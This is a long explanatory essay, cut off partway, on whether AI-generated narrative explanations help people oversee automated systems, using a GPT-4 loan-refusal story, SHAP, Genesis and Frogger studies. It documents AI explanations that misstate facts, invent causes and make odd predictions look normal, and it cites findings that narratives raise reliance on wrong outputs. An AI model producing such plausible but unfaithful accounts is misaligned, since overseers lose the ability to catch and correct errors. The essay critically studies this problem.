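# Narrative explanation and human oversight: whether stories help people understand, check and correct automated systems

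## The proposal that machines explain themselves through stories

A narrative explanation describes what an automated system did as a set of connected events or reasons. Computer scientists have proposed these explanations in response to a common complaint about artificial intelligence, that people who work with systems that assess borrowers, predict exam results or label photographs often cannot follow the results. Nearly everyone can follow a story, so they argue that more people would understand a system if they could read its workings as one, and that people who understand a system are better able to notice when it has gone wrong.

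### One refused loan, explained twice

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) explains a machine-learning model's prediction in two ways, using a case from a German credit-scoring data set. A 27-year-old married man applies for 750 Deutsche Mark (DM) of credit to pay for his education. He is unemployed, his account is overdrawn, and he has less than 100 DM in savings and at least three dependants. He has so far repaid his existing credit on time. The model predicts that he is a bad risk.

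One explanation was a chart of numbers showing how far each of the applicant's characteristics pushed the model's score towards approval or refusal. The other was a story written by GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI. Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same numbers and the applicant's details, and asked for a plausible, fluent account, in at most eight sentences, of why the scoring model could have made its prediction. GPT-4 wrote about a young, unemployed person whose overdrawn account weighed most heavily against him, and concluded that the scoring model seems to stress financial stability and sources of income.

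Suppose a bank employee has to check the refusal for mistakes before signing it off. The story is easier for her to read than the chart, but it contains an error. It says the applicant lives in "their own house", while his record lists his housing as "rent". GPT-4 also seems to have got the loan wrong, turning the 750 DM in the application into a loan that he "recently took". The employee could catch both mistakes in a minute with the record open beside the story, but not from the story alone, because nothing in the prose looks wrong.

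Another oddity comes from the model itself, which counted the applicant's record of prompt repayment against him. That may have an innocent statistical explanation, but a loan officer would have good reason to question it. On a chart, it is one of as many as twenty entries, with an unexpected sign. The story has the real advantage of putting the oddity into words, but it then makes it seem unremarkable. GPT-4 wrote that the negative value suggests that the AI "notes some risk associated with this factor", which restates the number as if it were a reason.

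So the employee has to check the account against the record and the model's output against what she knows about borrowers and banking. Both checks are part of oversight, which is a person's ability to notice that a system has gone wrong, say what is wrong, and stop or correct it.

### What the explanations are made of

The loan chart is an example of feature attribution, a family of methods that give each input a number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down. Martens and colleagues used SHAP, a popular method of this kind. SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides up the difference between that average and the output for the case at hand:

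score for this applicant = average score + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

Suppose, using invented figures, that the average applicant scores 0.70, where 1 means certain to be creditworthy. The overdrawn account contributes −0.20, unemployment −0.12, low savings −0.08 and owning property +0.05, and the other factors cancel out. The applicant's score is then 0.35, and the model rejects him. Added to the average, the contributions give exactly his score, which makes them useful for tracking how each factor changed it, but they don't show why unemployment should lower the score by 0.12.

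Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change, for instance "with a positive balance, the model would have approved this applicant". Martens and colleagues also tried this on photographs. An image classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and the label changed when they blurred a cloud in the picture, which showed that the cloud mattered. The story GPT-4 wrote from this finding went further, suggesting that the cloud's shape and position might resemble the trail of a missile launch.

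This explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the classifier's output. The blurring test supports the part about the cloud but not the part about the trail. The trail is a reason a person might give for making the same mistake. An explanation like this, offered without showing that it matches the system's own process, is usually called a rationalisation. A rationalisation can be correct, but its reader has no way to tell.

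*How good is my story?* (2024) makes a similar distinction for stories generated from SHAP values. Its method compares a story's statements with the SHAP table and treats separately any assumptions added by the language model that the table can neither confirm nor refute. A story that matches the table perfectly can still mislead readers about the system, because the table is itself a summary of the model.

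Researchers use "narrative" in both a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, a narrative explanation is a story, with ordered events, causes that connect them and a purpose that someone pursues. *The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, 2018) gives a similar definition but leaves out the purpose. It defines an inner story as a collection of descriptions of properties, relations, actions and events, connected by constraints such as cause, enablement and time. An inner story needs no narrative arc, and no beginning, middle and end. In the loose sense, any explanation in flowing prose counts. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses "narratives" for explanations in natural language, which covers plain prose such as "the large living area raised the predicted price of this house".

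The loan story falls somewhere between the two. It has a central character and many causes, but hardly any sequence. The facts about the applicant's savings, housing and employment all hold at the same time, and the writer chooses their order, which does not reflect a sequence of events inside the model. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task over many steps and shows its user a trace, which is a record of its steps, actions and stated reasons. The trace has a real chronology, which a story can follow or distort.

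"Narrative" is a loose term, which makes the experiments harder to interpret. When people do better with a "narrative" than with a SHAP chart, the story form may have helped, or it may have helped simply to replace a technical graphic with English sentences. Only comparing a story with plain prose of the same content can separate these explanations.

### Riedl's hypothesis and Winston's suggestion

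Riedl (2016), a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, stated the proposal in its general form in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*. This position paper is mostly about computers that can craft, tell and understand stories, and so communicate, teach and entertain better. Riedl wrote that users find present systems an "alien" sort of intelligence, whose decisions can be hard to make sense of. In a single paragraph on explanation, he argued that any process or procedure can be told as a narrative, so an AI system can narrate how it came to a conclusion or why it performed an action, and can also convey counterfactuals this way. He hypothesised that non-expert operators will understand such explanations more easily, "since the human mind is tuned for narrative understanding".

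He called this a hypothesis and reported no test of it. His premise that any process can be told as a narrative is hard to dispute, but any process can also be told as several narratives, and some of them will be false. Even if the premise is true, the story the bank employee is given about the refused loan may be wrong.

Riedl himself gave a reason for caution while writing about a different problem, how computers could learn common sense from stories. Human storytellers leave out whatever they assume their audience already knows. A news report about a bank robbery describes what made that robbery different and omits what all robberies share, so a computer learning from such stories would lack that common knowledge. Riedl did not apply this point to oversight, but the same omissions could be a problem for an overseer, because a fault in an automated process may well be in a routine step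 that a competent storyteller would leave out.

*Self-Aware Problem Solving* (Winston, 2018) came closer to a working example. Patrick Winston, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the development of Genesis, a program that reads short stories in simple English and answers questions about them. In his scenario, Genesis works on the question of whether "Lu kill[ed] Shan because America is individualistic" and, as it does so, builds a story of its own problem solving in its internal language. It can use that story to describe in English what it is doing. Winston suggested that the ideas behind this ability "will lead to more trustworthy systems".

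The proposal rests on a theory of the human mind. In *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* (2011), Winston proposed that the mechanisms people use to tell, understand and recombine stories are what separates human intelligence from that of other primates. Winston and Holmes went further, arguing that problem solving is built on story understanding, a position they describe as controversial. They also predicted that future AI applications will think and explain themselves as people do.

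On this view, the machine thinks in stories, and its explanation in English reports that thinking. This gives the argument about trust some force, because the answer and the explanation come from the same source. For the refused loan, however, one model made the prediction, SHAP summarised it, and GPT-4 wrote the explanation. Any trust that Winston's design may earn therefore does not extend to a story that a second system writes afterwards.

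Even Genesis fills gaps when it reads. It concludes that Macduff killed Macbeth because Macbeth had angered him, a link that is not in the plot summary of *Macbeth*. Winston remarked that people do not always kill those who anger them, and explained that Genesis inserts the connection because the text offers no other explanation. This is a sensible way to read Shakespeare, but if a machine's account of its own decision included a cause only because it was plausible and nothing better was available, that explanation would be a rationalisation.

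Being trustworthy is also different from being trusted. A system is trustworthy when it deserves to be relied on, and people trust it when they are willing to rely on it. An explanation can make people more willing to rely on a system without changing how good the system is.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The case for narrative explanation bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the rest.

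The mildest claim is that stories are easier to follow than charts or tables. Martens and colleagues asked people to rate on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the narratives were easy to interpret. Such ratings are a fair test because the claim is about how reading feels to the reader.

A bolder claim is that stories give people a more accurate understanding of the system. Testing it requires questions with known answers rather than opinions, because people can feel that they understand something and be wrong. Martens and colleagues also included some questions of this kind. They cast respondents as bank employees and asked which one-sentence summary best described why an applicant had received a given assessment, and how the model's decision would be likely to shift if two features rose or fell. The second question tests simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what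 the system will do on a new or altered input. Simulatability does not depend on whether the model is right. An employee who correctly predicts that prompt repayment will lower an applicant's score has understood the model, including what may be a fault in it.

To test the claim that stories improve decisions, researchers have to know the right answer in each case and compare how often people reach it with and without the story. They can easily end up measuring agreement with the model instead. Martens and colleagues also asked their respondents what credit decision they would make, and recorded whether it matched the model's. They openly called the decision subjective, but a respondent who agreed with a mistaken refusal would still have raised the score.

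The claim that matters for oversight is that stories help people correct the system, which requires more than making a good decision. An employee who overrules the refusal has settled one case. If she can also report that the model penalises people for repaying on time, the bank can investigate the fault and perhaps repair it. An experiment that records only a choice between "approve" and "refuse" cannot show whether people can identify such a fault.

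Any of these tests also needs something to compare the story with, such as the bare prediction, a chart, plain prose or a placebic explanation. A placebic explanation is a text that looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. If people trust or follow the system as much with the placebic text as with the real story, the story's content isn't why they do so.

### The legal reasons

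European law gives two reasons for explanations that people can read, and they concern different readers. Martens and colleagues cite Article 12 and Recital 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, as a legal reason for narratives. The GDPR's principle of transparency requires information to be concise, easy to access and easy to understand, in clear and plain language, with visualisation added where appropriate. This is certainly a reason to use plain words, but a story is only one way to supply them, and the mention of visualisation also allows for a chart. The reader whom the GDPR protects is the person whose data is used, in this case the man who wanted the loan.

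The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14, its rule on human oversight, lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also includes the ability to decide when not to use the system in its summary of the article.

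Narrative explanation could help with one of these aims by making the output easier to interpret. But if a story makes the output more convincing whether or not it is right, it strengthens automation bias, which the overseer is supposed to stay aware of. The overseer is required only to be aware of the bias, not to be free of it, and an employee who knows about it can still sign off the refusal.

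Article 14 does not yet bind lenders or the suppliers of their systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, postponed the obligations for credit assessment and the Act's other stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in service before the date that applies to it generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

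### Measuring oversight in 100 cases

Claims about decisions and correction can be tested once both are measured, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a person decides 100 cases, each with two options, such as "approve" and "refuse". A system recommends an option in every case and is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer.

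When each recommendation comes with a story, the person follows 65 of the 70 right recommendations instead of 60, and 20 of the 30 wrong ones instead of 15.

| Measure | How to work it out | Without a story | With a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | share of all cases in which the person follows the system | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy | right outputs followed plus wrong outputs rejected, out of 100 | 60 + 15 = 75% | 65 + 10 = 75% |
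| Overreliance | share of wrong outputs that the person follows | 15 of 30, or 50% | 20 of 30, or 67% |
| Error-catching rate | share of wrong outputs that the person rejects or corrects | 15 of 30, or 50% | 10 of 30, or 33% |
| Discrimination | rate of following right outputs minus rate of following wrong ones | 86% − 50% = 36 points | 93% − 67% = 26 points |

Reliance is how often a person follows the system, and whether a high figure is good depends on which outputs the person follows. Overreliance is how often a person follows the system when it is wrong. In a task with two options, the error-catching rate is 100% minus the overreliance rate. With more options, a person can reject a wrong output and still pick another wrong answer, so researchers have to specify whether they are counting rejections or successful corrections. Discrimination is how much more often a person follows the system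 when it is right than when it is wrong. It is zero for a person who follows every recommendation, and also for one who tosses a coin to decide whether to follow each recommendation.

With the story, the person accepts five good recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, but misses five errors they would otherwise have caught. They now catch a third of the system's errors instead of half, while their overall accuracy stays the same. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would therefore report that the story made no difference, and one who measured only reliance might report a success because people had become more willing to use a helpful tool. The five gains and five losses may not matter equally to the bank or its customers, since a bad loan and a wrongful refusal do different kinds of damage.

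In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with human participants. Participants relied more on AI predictions that came with narrative explanations than on predictions shown alone, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Confidence should be measured separately from accuracy. Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. Suppose that the person in the example felt on average 75% sure without the story and 85% sure with it. Accuracy is 75% both times, so confidence matches accuracy without the story but is ten points too high with it. These averages don't show whether a person is surer in the cases that turn out well, which is also useful to know. Marusich and colleagues measured this kind of calibration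 by asking participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after each choice, then analysing how steeply accuracy rose with the rating. Good calibration is useful to an overseer because she can use her doubts to decide which cases to check again.

The arithmetic behind the table also explains why accuracy is a poor guide to oversight when a system is good. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *a* the rate at which a person follows it when it is right, and *b* the rate when it is wrong. Then:

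reliance = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

The more accurate the system, the more the person's overall accuracy depends on *a* and the less it depends on *b*. If the same person, with the same rates as in the table, uses a system that is right in 95 cases out of 100, they get about 84 cases right without the story and about 90 with it. By the usual measure the story is now a clear improvement, even though it still lowers the error-catching rate from a half to a third. A person who accepted every recommendation without reading would do better than either, with 95 cases right, but would catch none of the five errors.

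## How a system's record is turned into a story

How much a reader can reliably learn from a narrative explanation depends on the record it was written from. Genesis, Patrick Winston's story-reading program, keeps a record of its own steps and retells them in English. A neural network that Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their colleagues built to explain moves in the video game Frogger receives the layout of the board and the move, but nothing about how the player chose it. When GPT-4 explained the refused loan, it had a table of numbers summarising another model's prediction. All of these programs produce fluent reasons, and a reader who sees only the sentences can't tell how much information they were based on.

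### Genesis retells its own steps

Genesis reads stories of up to about 100 sentences. *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System* (Winston, 2014) describes how. START, a program by Boris Katz, breaks up each sentence, and Genesis builds the pieces into an "inner language" of relations and events. Winston and Holmes give the example "a bird flew to a tree because a cat appeared". In the inner language, this becomes a *cause* relation between the cat's appearance and the bird's flight, with the tree in the flight's destination slot. Genesis can then search for causes directly, however the original sentence was worded.

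Next, Genesis adds what the story leaves out. Its developers write rules for it in English, such as "If X kills Y, then Y becomes dead", and Genesis applies each rule whenever its conditions hold. Rules containing "may" are weaker. They supply a cause only for an event that is already in the story and has no known cause. One such rule linked Macduff's anger to his killing of Macbeth. Genesis's English answers keep some of this uncertainty. When a user asks why Michael killed Fabiano in a mafia version of the play, Genesis answers that it was "probably because Fabiano angers Michael".

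Genesis also records its own work when it answers harder questions. In one of its stories, taken from a psychological study, Lu, a Chinese student in America, shoots his adviser, himself and a fellow student called Shan. A user asks whether Lu killed Shan because America glorifies violence. Genesis answers such questions by following instructions written as tiny stories in English. To find out whether one thing caused another, it checks that both are in the story and then searches for a path of causes between them. If the supposed cause is missing, it checks whether that cause is among its own beliefs.

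Lu's story contains nothing about America glorifying violence, but Winston and Holmes set up one version of Genesis to model a Chinese reader who believes that America does. This version retrieves the belief, adds it to the story and finds a path: Lu studied in America, became vicious and then murderous, envied Shan and killed him. It therefore answers yes. A version that models an American reader has no such belief to retrieve, so it answers no.

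Genesis records each step in the inner language as it works. In one example, the steps were to check whether one thing caused the other, check whether Genesis held that belief, conclude that it did, confirm that the killing was in the story, and draw a conclusion. The explanation is this list translated into English. Winston noted that Genesis can also summarise the list, look for concepts in it and find similar cases of problem solving.

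An overseer who finds the conclusion absurd can use this record to identify the step that produced it. The line "I believe America glorifies violence" shows that a crucial premise came from a stock of beliefs, not from the facts of the case. The explanation is faithful because it reports steps the program took, but the answer may still be wrong. The record also shows that the question changed Genesis's reading of the story. Before the question, the reading had 41 elements from the text, 8 deductions and 1 explanation. Afterwards, it had 42, 11 and 6.

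The record doesn't cover every step, though. The instruction to search for a path ends by calling findPath, a piece of ordinary program code whose inner workings don't enter the story. Winston and Holmes compare this to drinking from a glass. People can describe reaching, lifting and tilting, but when asked how they close their fingers, they can only say that they will it and it happens. If a bug made findPath jump between two unconnected events, Genesis would still report that it had searched and found a path. Genesis can narrate many of the steps in its reasoning, but in a neural network that scores loan applicants, almost all of the reasoning would be missing from the story, as the workings of findPath are here.

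Retelling can introduce further errors, even when the record is perfect. Genesis adjusts its account to a model of what its reader knows. For a reader who knows very little, it includes general principles as well as events, such as that someone who dies also becomes incapacitated. The same machinery can slant a story. When a user asks it to make the woodcutter in *Hansel and Gretel* likeable, Genesis emphasises sentences that flatter him and deletes those that don't. Every remaining sentence could match the record, and an overseer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

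Winston and Holmes describe developers using Genesis's output to repair it. The program was finding Pyrrhic victories in too many stories. Its definition required only that someone come to harm after becoming happy, so the developers tightened it to require that the person end up incapacitated. They could find the fault because they had written the definition in English and knew what they meant by it, advantages that a bank employee using a scoring model lacks.

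Genesis achieves this clarity only within a narrow range. Its developers supplied about a hundred common-sense rules by hand, and it can read stories written for people only after someone rewrites them in simpler English. Winston and Holmes call their results illustrations rather than demonstrations. They aimed to model how people understand stories and did not test whether Genesis's explanations help anyone oversee a machine.

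### Frogger and the reasons a player might give

In Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. A program can learn the game through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. In one common method, the program assigns a value to every move in every situation and picks the move with the highest value. Any move can then be accurately explained by saying that it had the highest value, but most people can't use that explanation.

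Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed explaining an agent's move with the reason a human player might give for the same move. They wrote that a rationalisation "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", although it should give some insight into what the agent is doing. Its advantages were that people without technical training could follow it and a program could produce it quickly enough for people and machines to work together in real time.

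To collect such reasons, the researchers asked 12 people to think aloud while playing. The players then matched their transcribed remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers also wrote a grammar, a set of rules for generating similar remarks in any situation on the board, so that each test would have a known right answer. They used the grammar's sentences to train a neural network of a type common in machine translation. The network takes the board before the move, the move and the board afterwards, all as strings of symbols, and "translates" them into English.

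On examples held back from training, the network's sentence fitted the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the board was. Always choosing the most common rule would have succeeded 17% to 20% of the time. These figures measure whether the network made the remark that the grammar prescribes for the situation, not whether the remark gives the agent's reason for moving.

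Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the artificial sentences with real speech. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move and turned on the microphone so they could explain it. Software transcribed the explanations, and players could correct the transcripts. This produced over 2,000 moves with explanations. The new network generated sentences such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log". Others were less polished, including one that mentions a "law" moving across the screen, probably because the speech software had misheard "log" and the network had learned the mistake.

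The sentence about the next log gives a purpose and an order of events, so it is a small story in the strict sense. But the network takes the purpose from people who made similar moves. Its input contains the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left, but not the values a game-playing program uses to compare its options. Two programs might both step left from the same square, one because it has learned that the log is within reach and the other because a bug sends it left on every third turn. The network would receive the same input for both and write the same sentence, so an overseer could not tell from it which program had the bug.

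In the 2017 experiment, 53 adults imagined that they were stuck inside a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that behaved identically, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave humanlike reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. Participants found the robot that gave reasons significantly more satisfying than the other two, and ranked the one that announced its moves second. One participant felt that the first robot was "like a friend rather than a robot". Another said that its explanations let them get into its mind, although the network that generated the explanations had no access to the robot's internal workings.

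The 2019 experiments used a harder comparison. In the first, 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had chosen as the best human remark for that move. Participants rated how confident each explanation made them in the character's ability, how human it seemed, how well it justified the move, and whether it helped them understand the character's behavior. The network's explanations scored higher than the random remarks on all four measures, and the best human remarks scored higher than the network's.

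A random remark is a weak baseline, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge, and beating it shows mainly that the network's sentences aren't nonsense. The participants' written comments are more informative. One participant lost confidence in explanations that mentioned an object that wasn't there. Participants could catch that kind of error because the board was on the screen, but nothing on it showed the reason for the move.

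Human players made the moves in the videos, and the researchers had the network explain them afterwards. When participants agreed that a sentence had helped them understand the agent, they were judging how well it fit a person's move. Their ratings are a fair test of whether the sentences sound plausible, but because no program chose the moves, they cannot test whether the sentences are faithful to a program's decision.

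Another comparison in the same work points to a conflict between what people like and what a program uses. Ehsan and colleagues built one version of the network that received only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, and another that received the whole board. They had found that a program could learn to play well from a limited window, so the whole-board version could mention distant cars and logs that such a program never took into account.

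The whole-board explanations were more detailed, and people preferred them. In an experiment with 65 participants, 48 said the whole-board explanations gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 said the narrow ones did. When asked which style they would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake, 46 chose the whole-board style and 17 the narrow one. An overseer most needs to know the true cause after a mistake, but a whole-board explanation could easily mention something that had played no part.

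By 2019 the researchers had switched from "rationalization" to "rationale", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses. Their 2017 paper had proposed a useful follow-up experiment, which was to add more and more errors to the rationalisations and see how inaccurate they could become before people's confidence dropped.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Unlike the Frogger network, a language model that narrates a SHAP table works from numbers that come from the model whose prediction it is explaining. SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs, such as the applicant's savings, and the winnings are the difference between his score and the average score.

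The difficulty is that an input's effect can depend on what the model already knows about the applicant. SHAP deals with this by averaging the effect over every order in which the inputs could become known. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

S is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sum runs over every such set. The term *v*(S) is the model's expected score when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that score when *i* is also known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

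An invented model has only two inputs. The average applicant scores 0.70. The expected score is 0.50 for someone with an overdrawn account, 0.60 for someone who is unemployed, and 0.30 for someone who is both overdrawn and unemployed.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Effect of the overdrawn account | Effect of unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Account first | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
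| Unemployment first | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The two contributions add up to −0.40, which takes the average of 0.70 down to the applicant's 0.30. But the contributions are averages, so they don't show that unemployment lowers an applicant's score by 0.20 if his account is overdrawn and by only 0.10 otherwise. A language model given only −0.25 and −0.15 cannot infer this. It may write that the applicant lost points for being overdrawn and further points for being unemployed, as if these were separate penalties, and nothing in its table would contradict it.

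### The prompt behind the credit story

Martens and colleagues call their stories XAIstories, after "explainable AI". For the stories that use SHAP values, they give GPT-4 a prompt with a fixed structure. It first describes the data set, what the model predicts and what each input means. It then explains how SHAP works and gives the model's prediction and whether it was correct. Next, they ask for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that uses the largest SHAP values, whether positive or negative, explains only the most important inputs and ends with a summary. The prompt ends with a table of each input's value and SHAP value.

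The research prompt for GPT-4 includes whether the prediction was right, which is possible with old data because the outcome is known. A bank employee needs the explanation while the bank is still deciding whether to lend, before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. Because a writer who knows the outcome can shape the account around it, stories from the research prompt may differ from those a bank could get in use.

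Asking for a "plausible" account means asking for one that readers would believe, and the most believable account of a strange prediction may be one that makes it look normal. Martens and colleagues also give persuasion as a reason for the closing summary and the length limit, citing research on science communication. A persuasive format suits someone who has to pass on a decision that others have already checked, but it is riskier for someone who has to check the decision.

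Restricting the story to the largest values keeps it easy to follow, since SHAP gives a number to every input and the data sets in these experiments had roughly 25 to 40 inputs. But the prompt equates size with importance, and an overseer may care about an input with a small value because it should have had no influence.

GPT-4 will also write a story when it has no explanation of the model to work from. Martens and colleagues gave it a description of the lighthouse photograph and the label "missile", but not the result of the blurring test. GPT-4 suggested that the classifier had mistaken the lighthouse's long shape for a missile's silhouette. This guess is sensible, and it reads just as well as the story based on the test.

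### The credit story, line by line

Martens and colleagues print the story of the refused loan beside the applicant's data, so a reader can check one against the other. The printed version omits some of the story just before the closing summary.

GPT-4 begins with a "young, unemployed person with a significant savings amount less than 100 DM". The applicant's age (27), unemployment and savings match the table, but "significant" could mean either that the savings mattered a lot to the model or that they were large, which makes no sense for a sum under 100 DM. A hurried reader who takes it to mean "large" will assume that savings helped the applicant. Only the closing summary makes clear that they counted against him.

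The next sentence contains the mistake about his housing. The table lists "real estate" under property, and GPT-4 may have concluded that he lived in a house he owned. That would be an understandable error, but it still matters because a reader who knows something about lending might wonder why home ownership hadn't counted more in his favor. The sentence is correct that he had lived at his address for less than a year.

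GPT-4 then reports in one sentence that the applicant's balance is below zero and that this made the largest negative contribution. Both claims sound equally factual, but a reader can confirm only the first from the applicant's record. The second describes how the model used the balance, so the reader also needs the SHAP values to confirm it.

The sentence about the loan is the most muddled. In GPT-4's story, the applicant took 750 DM for his education "from a bank where they have a credit history" of credits "paid off duly". The amount and the purpose are right, but "bank" comes from a separate entry in the table, for other loans, and his credit history is in another, "existing credits paid back duly till now". The story combines these facts into a single event, in which he borrows from a bank that already knows him as a good customer, and the table doesn't support that. "Paid off" is also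 misleading, because keeping up with repayments is different from having cleared a loan.

After the remark about risk in his credit history, GPT-4 adds that his employment history weighs heavily against him because he is unemployed. The table lists unemployment twice, under employment history and under occupation, and the model may have counted both entries against him. An overseer would want to know that, but the printed story does not show that there are two entries.

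The summary lists his account, employment, savings and "recent credit amount" as the deciding factors. It doesn't explain why borrowing 750 DM, a small sum, should make him a greater risk. It also mentions "some positive factors" without naming them. GPT-4's closing remark about financial stability generalizes from one applicant to the model's overall policy, which the SHAP values for a single case can't support.

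These problems belong to different types, and catching each of them takes different information.

| Fault | Example from the credit story | What a person needs in order to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value: the story misstates a fact about the case | "Their own house" instead of "rent" | The applicant's record |
| Wrong direction: the story has a factor helping when it hurt, or the reverse | "Significant" savings, if the reader takes this to mean large | The SHAP values with their signs, and what a plus or minus means |
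| Invented cause: the story gives a reason that the evidence doesn't contain | A general emphasis on "financial stability" | New tests on the model itself |
| Omitted factor: the story leaves out something that affected the score | The unnamed "positive factors" | The full list of SHAP values |

It is easy to get the direction of an influence wrong because the meaning of a value's sign depends on what the score measures. A negative value counts against a loan applicant if the score measures his chance of repaying, but in his favor if it measures his chance of defaulting. A language model that mixes up the two can write a coherent story in which every influence is reversed.

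Omissions are the hardest to notice because the reader sees no sentence to doubt. The applicant's data include his sex, his marital status and whether he is a foreign worker, but the printed story mentions none of these. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to explain only the most important inputs. If being a foreign worker lowered his score by a moderate amount, GPT-4 could have followed the prompt and still left out the effect that a bank's compliance officer would most want to see.

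### Narrators with a second model to check them

Designers have tried using another language model to help look for these faults. Explingo, by Zytek, Pido and colleagues, uses a narrator to turn SHAP values into prose and a grader to score the prose for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. A designer could divide the work further by assigning framing, narrating and reviewing to separate agents.

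A reviewer that has both the data table and the draft can compare "their own house" in the draft with "rent" in the table and send the story back. It can do the same for a reversed sign. Omissions are harder to judge because a more complete story is also less concise, so somebody has to decide in advance which inputs the story must mention, however small their contributions. For the loan, the bank could require a sentence on every input that relates to sex or nationality.

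Scores given by a language model also need careful interpretation. If the model gave every narrative more than 4 out of 5, the scores would do little to distinguish a very good narrative from an acceptable one. They would also describe the text alone, so only experiments with people can show whether a highly rated narrative helps someone make a decision.

A reviewer that has only the table of SHAP values cannot test the causes a story invents. It can flag "financial stability" as a claim that goes beyond those values, but to find out whether the claim is true, someone has to change the applicant's data to show a positive balance or a steady job and run the scoring model again.

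## Why people find stories clear and convincing

A bank employee with many refusals to sign will seldom have time to run new tests on the scoring model, so she has to judge the story mostly by reading it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people understand, remember and believe stories, mainly using murder trials, school texts and persuasive messages. Their experiments give some reasons to expect that a story would help her check the model, and others to expect that it would make checking harder.

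### How jurors turn evidence into a story

Psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model to explain how jurors reach a verdict. Trial evidence arrives out of order. It also has gaps, because witnesses describe fragments, some key events had no witness, and the rules of evidence often keep out information about people's motives. According to *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987), jurors build a story to explain what they have heard. They learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best fits their story. The verdict therefore rests on the juror's own story instead of directly on the evidence.

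Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe a juror's story as a sequence of actions and events "glued together" by human motives and goals. The story contains more than the testimony because jurors infer missing events and motives from what they know about similar situations and about what a complete story should include. Hastie and Pennington list coherence among the qualities that make jurors accept a story and feel sure of it. A coherent story is consistent, plausible and complete.

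| Quality | What it means | Can the employee judge it from the loan story alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The story accounts for the evidence | No, she needs the full list of SHAP values |
| Consistency | The story doesn't contradict itself or evidence the juror believes | Partly, but she needs the record to see that "their own house" is wrong |
| Plausibility | The story fits what usually happens in the world | Yes, if she knows about lending |
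| Completeness | The story has all its expected parts, including the links between events | She can see whether a link is there, but not whether GPT-4 made it up |
| Uniqueness | No other coherent story explains the evidence | No, because GPT-4 wrote only one |

Jurors are better placed than the employee because they hear the evidence and usually a rival account. Even so, they can confuse their story with the evidence. In an earlier study, Pennington and Hastie tested people's memory after they had chosen a verdict. Participants were more likely to "recognize" sentences from the story that matched their verdict, including sentences that had never been part of the evidence. This didn't prove that stories cause verdicts, since people might choose a verdict first and then invent a story to justify it.

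To test for cause and effect, Pennington and Hastie had 130 students listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial and choose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defense. Fifty sentences supported each side. The researchers changed only the order of the sentences within each side's case, which followed either the order of events ("story order") or the order of testimony in court ("witness order"). The prosecution always went first. The table gives the share of students who chose "guilty".

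| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

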